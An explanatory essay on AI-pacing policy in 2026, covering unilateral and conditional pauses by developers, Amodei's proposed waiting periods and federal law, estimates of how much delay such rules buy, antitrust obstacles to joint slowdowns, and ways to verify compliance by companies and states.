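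Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It would not go first, because a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. In Gan's model, though, if one of three developers almost stops, that achieves 27% of what a rule binding all three would achieve.

A company could also pause on a trial basis. Irving (2026) suggests in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that one developer halt its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. The developer could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. If nobody followed within two months, it would lose about two months, but it would have found out whether its rivals were only waiting for someone else to go first.

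Some people think an AI company should stop even if its rivals continue. The blogger Scott Alexander called this position "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA) and argued against it. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander thinks a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen, and without one he wants the companies that worry most about alignment to be ahead. Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point, but expects that reasonable forms of SURA would help even if the race went on.

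Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, bases the case for SURA on the moral principle that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it. The principle matters in practice only if one company's exit would delay the disaster, and Alexander doubts that it would.

In an essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" among American companies that are "rarely more than a few months apart".

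The delay may have mattered less than it appears. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continued. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

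### Spending a lead on safety

Alexander's fallback is for the careful companies to race ahead, build the longest lead they can, and pause just before AI becomes dangerous. They would use the pause to work on its safety, then release it at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up.

If the leader stops completely, a follower that is L months behind and develops at s times its present speed catches up after L/s months. With a four-month lead, the leader has four months if the follower keeps its pace (s = 1) and 2.7 months if the follower speeds up by half. Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't gain the leader more time for care. If the follower keeps its pace, a leader at half speed stays ahead for eight months but does four months' worth of development in that time, so it still gains only four months for extra care.

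A follower that depends on copying may slow down when the leader does, which would make s less than 1. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because it would have no new American models to distil or algorithms to use. The leading American companies can't count on the same effect among themselves, since each does its own frontier research.

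A leader also has to know how long its lead is. On Epoch's index, OpenAI caught up with Anthropic in eight days in November. If Anthropic had planned four months of safety work based on that lead, it would have had to abandon the plan in the second week. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, predicts that the company will have less than a month of lead time available when it needs to slow down.

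According to CA23, Anthropic is following this strategy. Amodei denies it. He uses "race to the top" to mean setting an example that other companies feel pressure to follow, not finishing a safe AI before someone else finishes a dangerous one. He concedes that the example has more influence when the leading company sets it, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Hurrying to gain a lead also uses up time for safety research. Suppose a company brings a dangerous model forward by six months to gain a four-month lead, then spends the whole lead on safety. It still releases the model two months earlier than if it hadn't hurried. The best defence of hurrying is that late months are worth more, because researchers can study the dangerous system itself and have it help them. In this example, a late month would have to be worth more than one and a half early ones. That is quite possible,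 but nobody has measured it, and the defence assumes that hurrying doesn't make rivals hurry as well.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that any company that believes it is the good one can follow the plan. Racing ahead works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, unlike the "asymmetric weapons" Alexander once praised, such as honest debate, which work better for people who are right. This is Tan's saviour premium again, in which both sides go first because each trusts itself more than the other.

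Alexander, the best-known defender of using a lead to slow down, answered that he had always preferred other solutions. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the careful companies second.

### From a staff petition to a proposed law

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that Amodei signed, as did several companies' chief scientists and co-founders. Critics asked why people who could slow the work themselves wanted the government to do it.

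Anthropic slowed some of its work for a while that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not just companies deciding case by case.

In September Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

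On 29 September the White House announced its Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general). The accord is voluntary for companies and has four layers of controls and audits, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it supports steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. It therefore takes up the part of his plan that sets a developer back least in the race.

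That second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. Regulators could block a company from training a model, using it internally or selling it. States could pass stricter laws. Amodei still rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

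### How much delay a waiting period buys

Amodei's proposal would limit speed through a waiting period. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own.

Lifland estimated how long such rules would delay two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

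| Waiting period | AI that can fully automate AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The delays are short because nobody has to stop work. If a company finishes a better model every 60 days and has to wait 60 days before using it, its researchers can keep working with the previous one. Each new model comes a little later because they build it with an older model than they otherwise would, and these delays add up.

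Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, Gould and Bostock's 126 days is only about a third of the low end of Amodei's "extra year or two".

The faster AI improves, the further a 60-day waiting period puts a company's own researchers behind its best model. If progress stays slow, the rule does little to hold the company back, so people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to oppose it.

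Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait. If AI passed the point of no return after six more generations of Claude, and all work stopped during each wait, the gain would be 6 × 14 = 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate. Even so, Häggström compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but calls the standard Anthropic sets for others "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence while also drawing them into a race to the top.

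### Stricter rules for one country

The AI Futures Project suggests several ways for the US government to go further. The simplest is to require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would end frontier training but let them keep earning money. A milder rule would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving about 5% for making AI more capable. The government could also bar companies from using models less than about nine months old for AI research.

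The most ambitious option is a cap on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company was creating, and the government might allow each a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe per month. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The 1% figure comes from an example in which AI has a 75% chance of irreversibly taking over if the transition runs at full speed. Pacing in the United States alone reduces this to around 40% while keeping the country ahead of China, which shows how little the group thinks one country can achieve alone.

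The group originally thought a cap on risk would be ideal if done well. By December, Lifland preferred to limit the compute that companies use for AI research, which an auditor can measure. Estimates of risk still depend on the assessor's judgement, so companies would press assessors to be lenient, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

### A gift to China, or to the leading companies

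Others think even mild pacing goes too far. Leavy, writing in UnHerd, called Anthropic's slowdown plan a gift to China. How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on the rule. A 60-day wait that delays American developers by about four months would use up between half and all of a lead of four to eight months if China kept its pace. It would use up less if Chinese developers slowed down for lack of American models to copy. A long halt would eventually eliminate the lead, so the AI Futures Project would have the United States speed up again if China were about to overtake it.

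Pacing could even lengthen the American lead in superhuman AI, where a lead matters most. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state, so China might steal a superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. With pacing, the companies might build it later but keep it from being stolen, provided they used the extra time to improve their security. The most demanding security measures would probably need the government's help.

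The other complaint is that a slowdown would protect the companies now in front. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. That June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. A slowdown would make Nvidia's chips less valuable, but a rule can favor established companies even if its critics have interests of their own. OpenAI, which has heavy losses, would save money if every company slowed down. If a slowdown applied only to the most advanced models, smaller companies would be free to catch up, but requiring expensive tests from every developer would hold them back.

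### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American companies that agreed to slow down together might be breaking the law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but condemn a few kinds without hearing a justification. Agreements to restrict output are the standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop or sell products.

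Safety may not be an accepted defense under antitrust law. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more lenient toward an agreement to slow down if it were meant to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm third parties, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

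In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four ways to organise a pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Companies could each pause voluntarily, agree in advance to pause together, sign up with a shared auditor, or be required by law to pause. Felstead finds little legal risk in purely voluntary pauses and much more in formal agreements, with the shared auditor in between. The features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need. The legal risk would largely disappear if Congress required the pause, since companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring.

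On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's first essay as the offer and Altman's public response as the acceptance. Amodei had written that some discussions would need a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

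Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to a defence bill (Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to keep new competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in the Washington Monthly (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*).

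The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate suggests. An agreement to limit the pace of development is the hardest form of cooperation to defend under antitrust law, so those who want a joint limit have good reason to ask for a law that binds everyone.

### Checking that a company complies

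A rule is of little use if companies can break it unnoticed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

A waiting period is relatively easy to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes one method. Each time a developer saves a new version of a model for testing, it sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. The waiting period starts on the day the auditor receives it. If the developer later shows the auditor which version its staff are using, the auditor can compute the fingerprint again and look up the date without learning anything about how the model works.

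A fingerprint can't reveal a model that the developer never registered. Auditors would also need to see what runs on the company's computers and decide whether it counts as AI research, which is why many proposals put evaluators inside the companies. Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers would make a secret project harder to hide.

Limits on compute also have loopholes. A company that had to reserve 70% of its compute for customers could pay one of those customers to generate training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Its quota of compute for safety research is harder to enforce, because it requires telling safety work from capability work. The group would make companies publish nearly everything they do with that compute, so a company that used it to make its models more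 capable would be paying for research that its competitors got free.

### An agreement between states

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and says little about international agreements. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI helping. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so gaining the extra years would require an international agreement. If Amodei is right that a year or two would suffice, a domestic rule might almost be enough.

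Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This is essentially Irving's conditional pause applied to a whole country. With a lead of about a year over China, the United States could risk pausing for a few months to negotiate.

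Governments are much harder to check than companies, because a state can tamper with its own data centres or hide chips in places nobody inspects. The AI Futures Project suggests devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and changes to data centres that would let them run existing models but not train new ones. Neither is ready for use on that scale. If the two countries agreed tomorrow, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips until inspectors had better ways to check them.

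An agreement could also leave the world in more danger if it collapsed. Chips would pile up while it lasted, and either side could then use them all at once to develop AI very quickly. The AI Futures Project has proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's compute if the agreement breaks down, but this would bring back many of the dangers of sabotage.

Before the Trump–Xi summit in September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing AI development, but their agreements that autumn set no limit on its speed. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the new dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a future limit. This would cost little and commit neither country to slowing down. If they ever agreed to switch off their chips, the preparation would shorten the time they had to keep them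 off.
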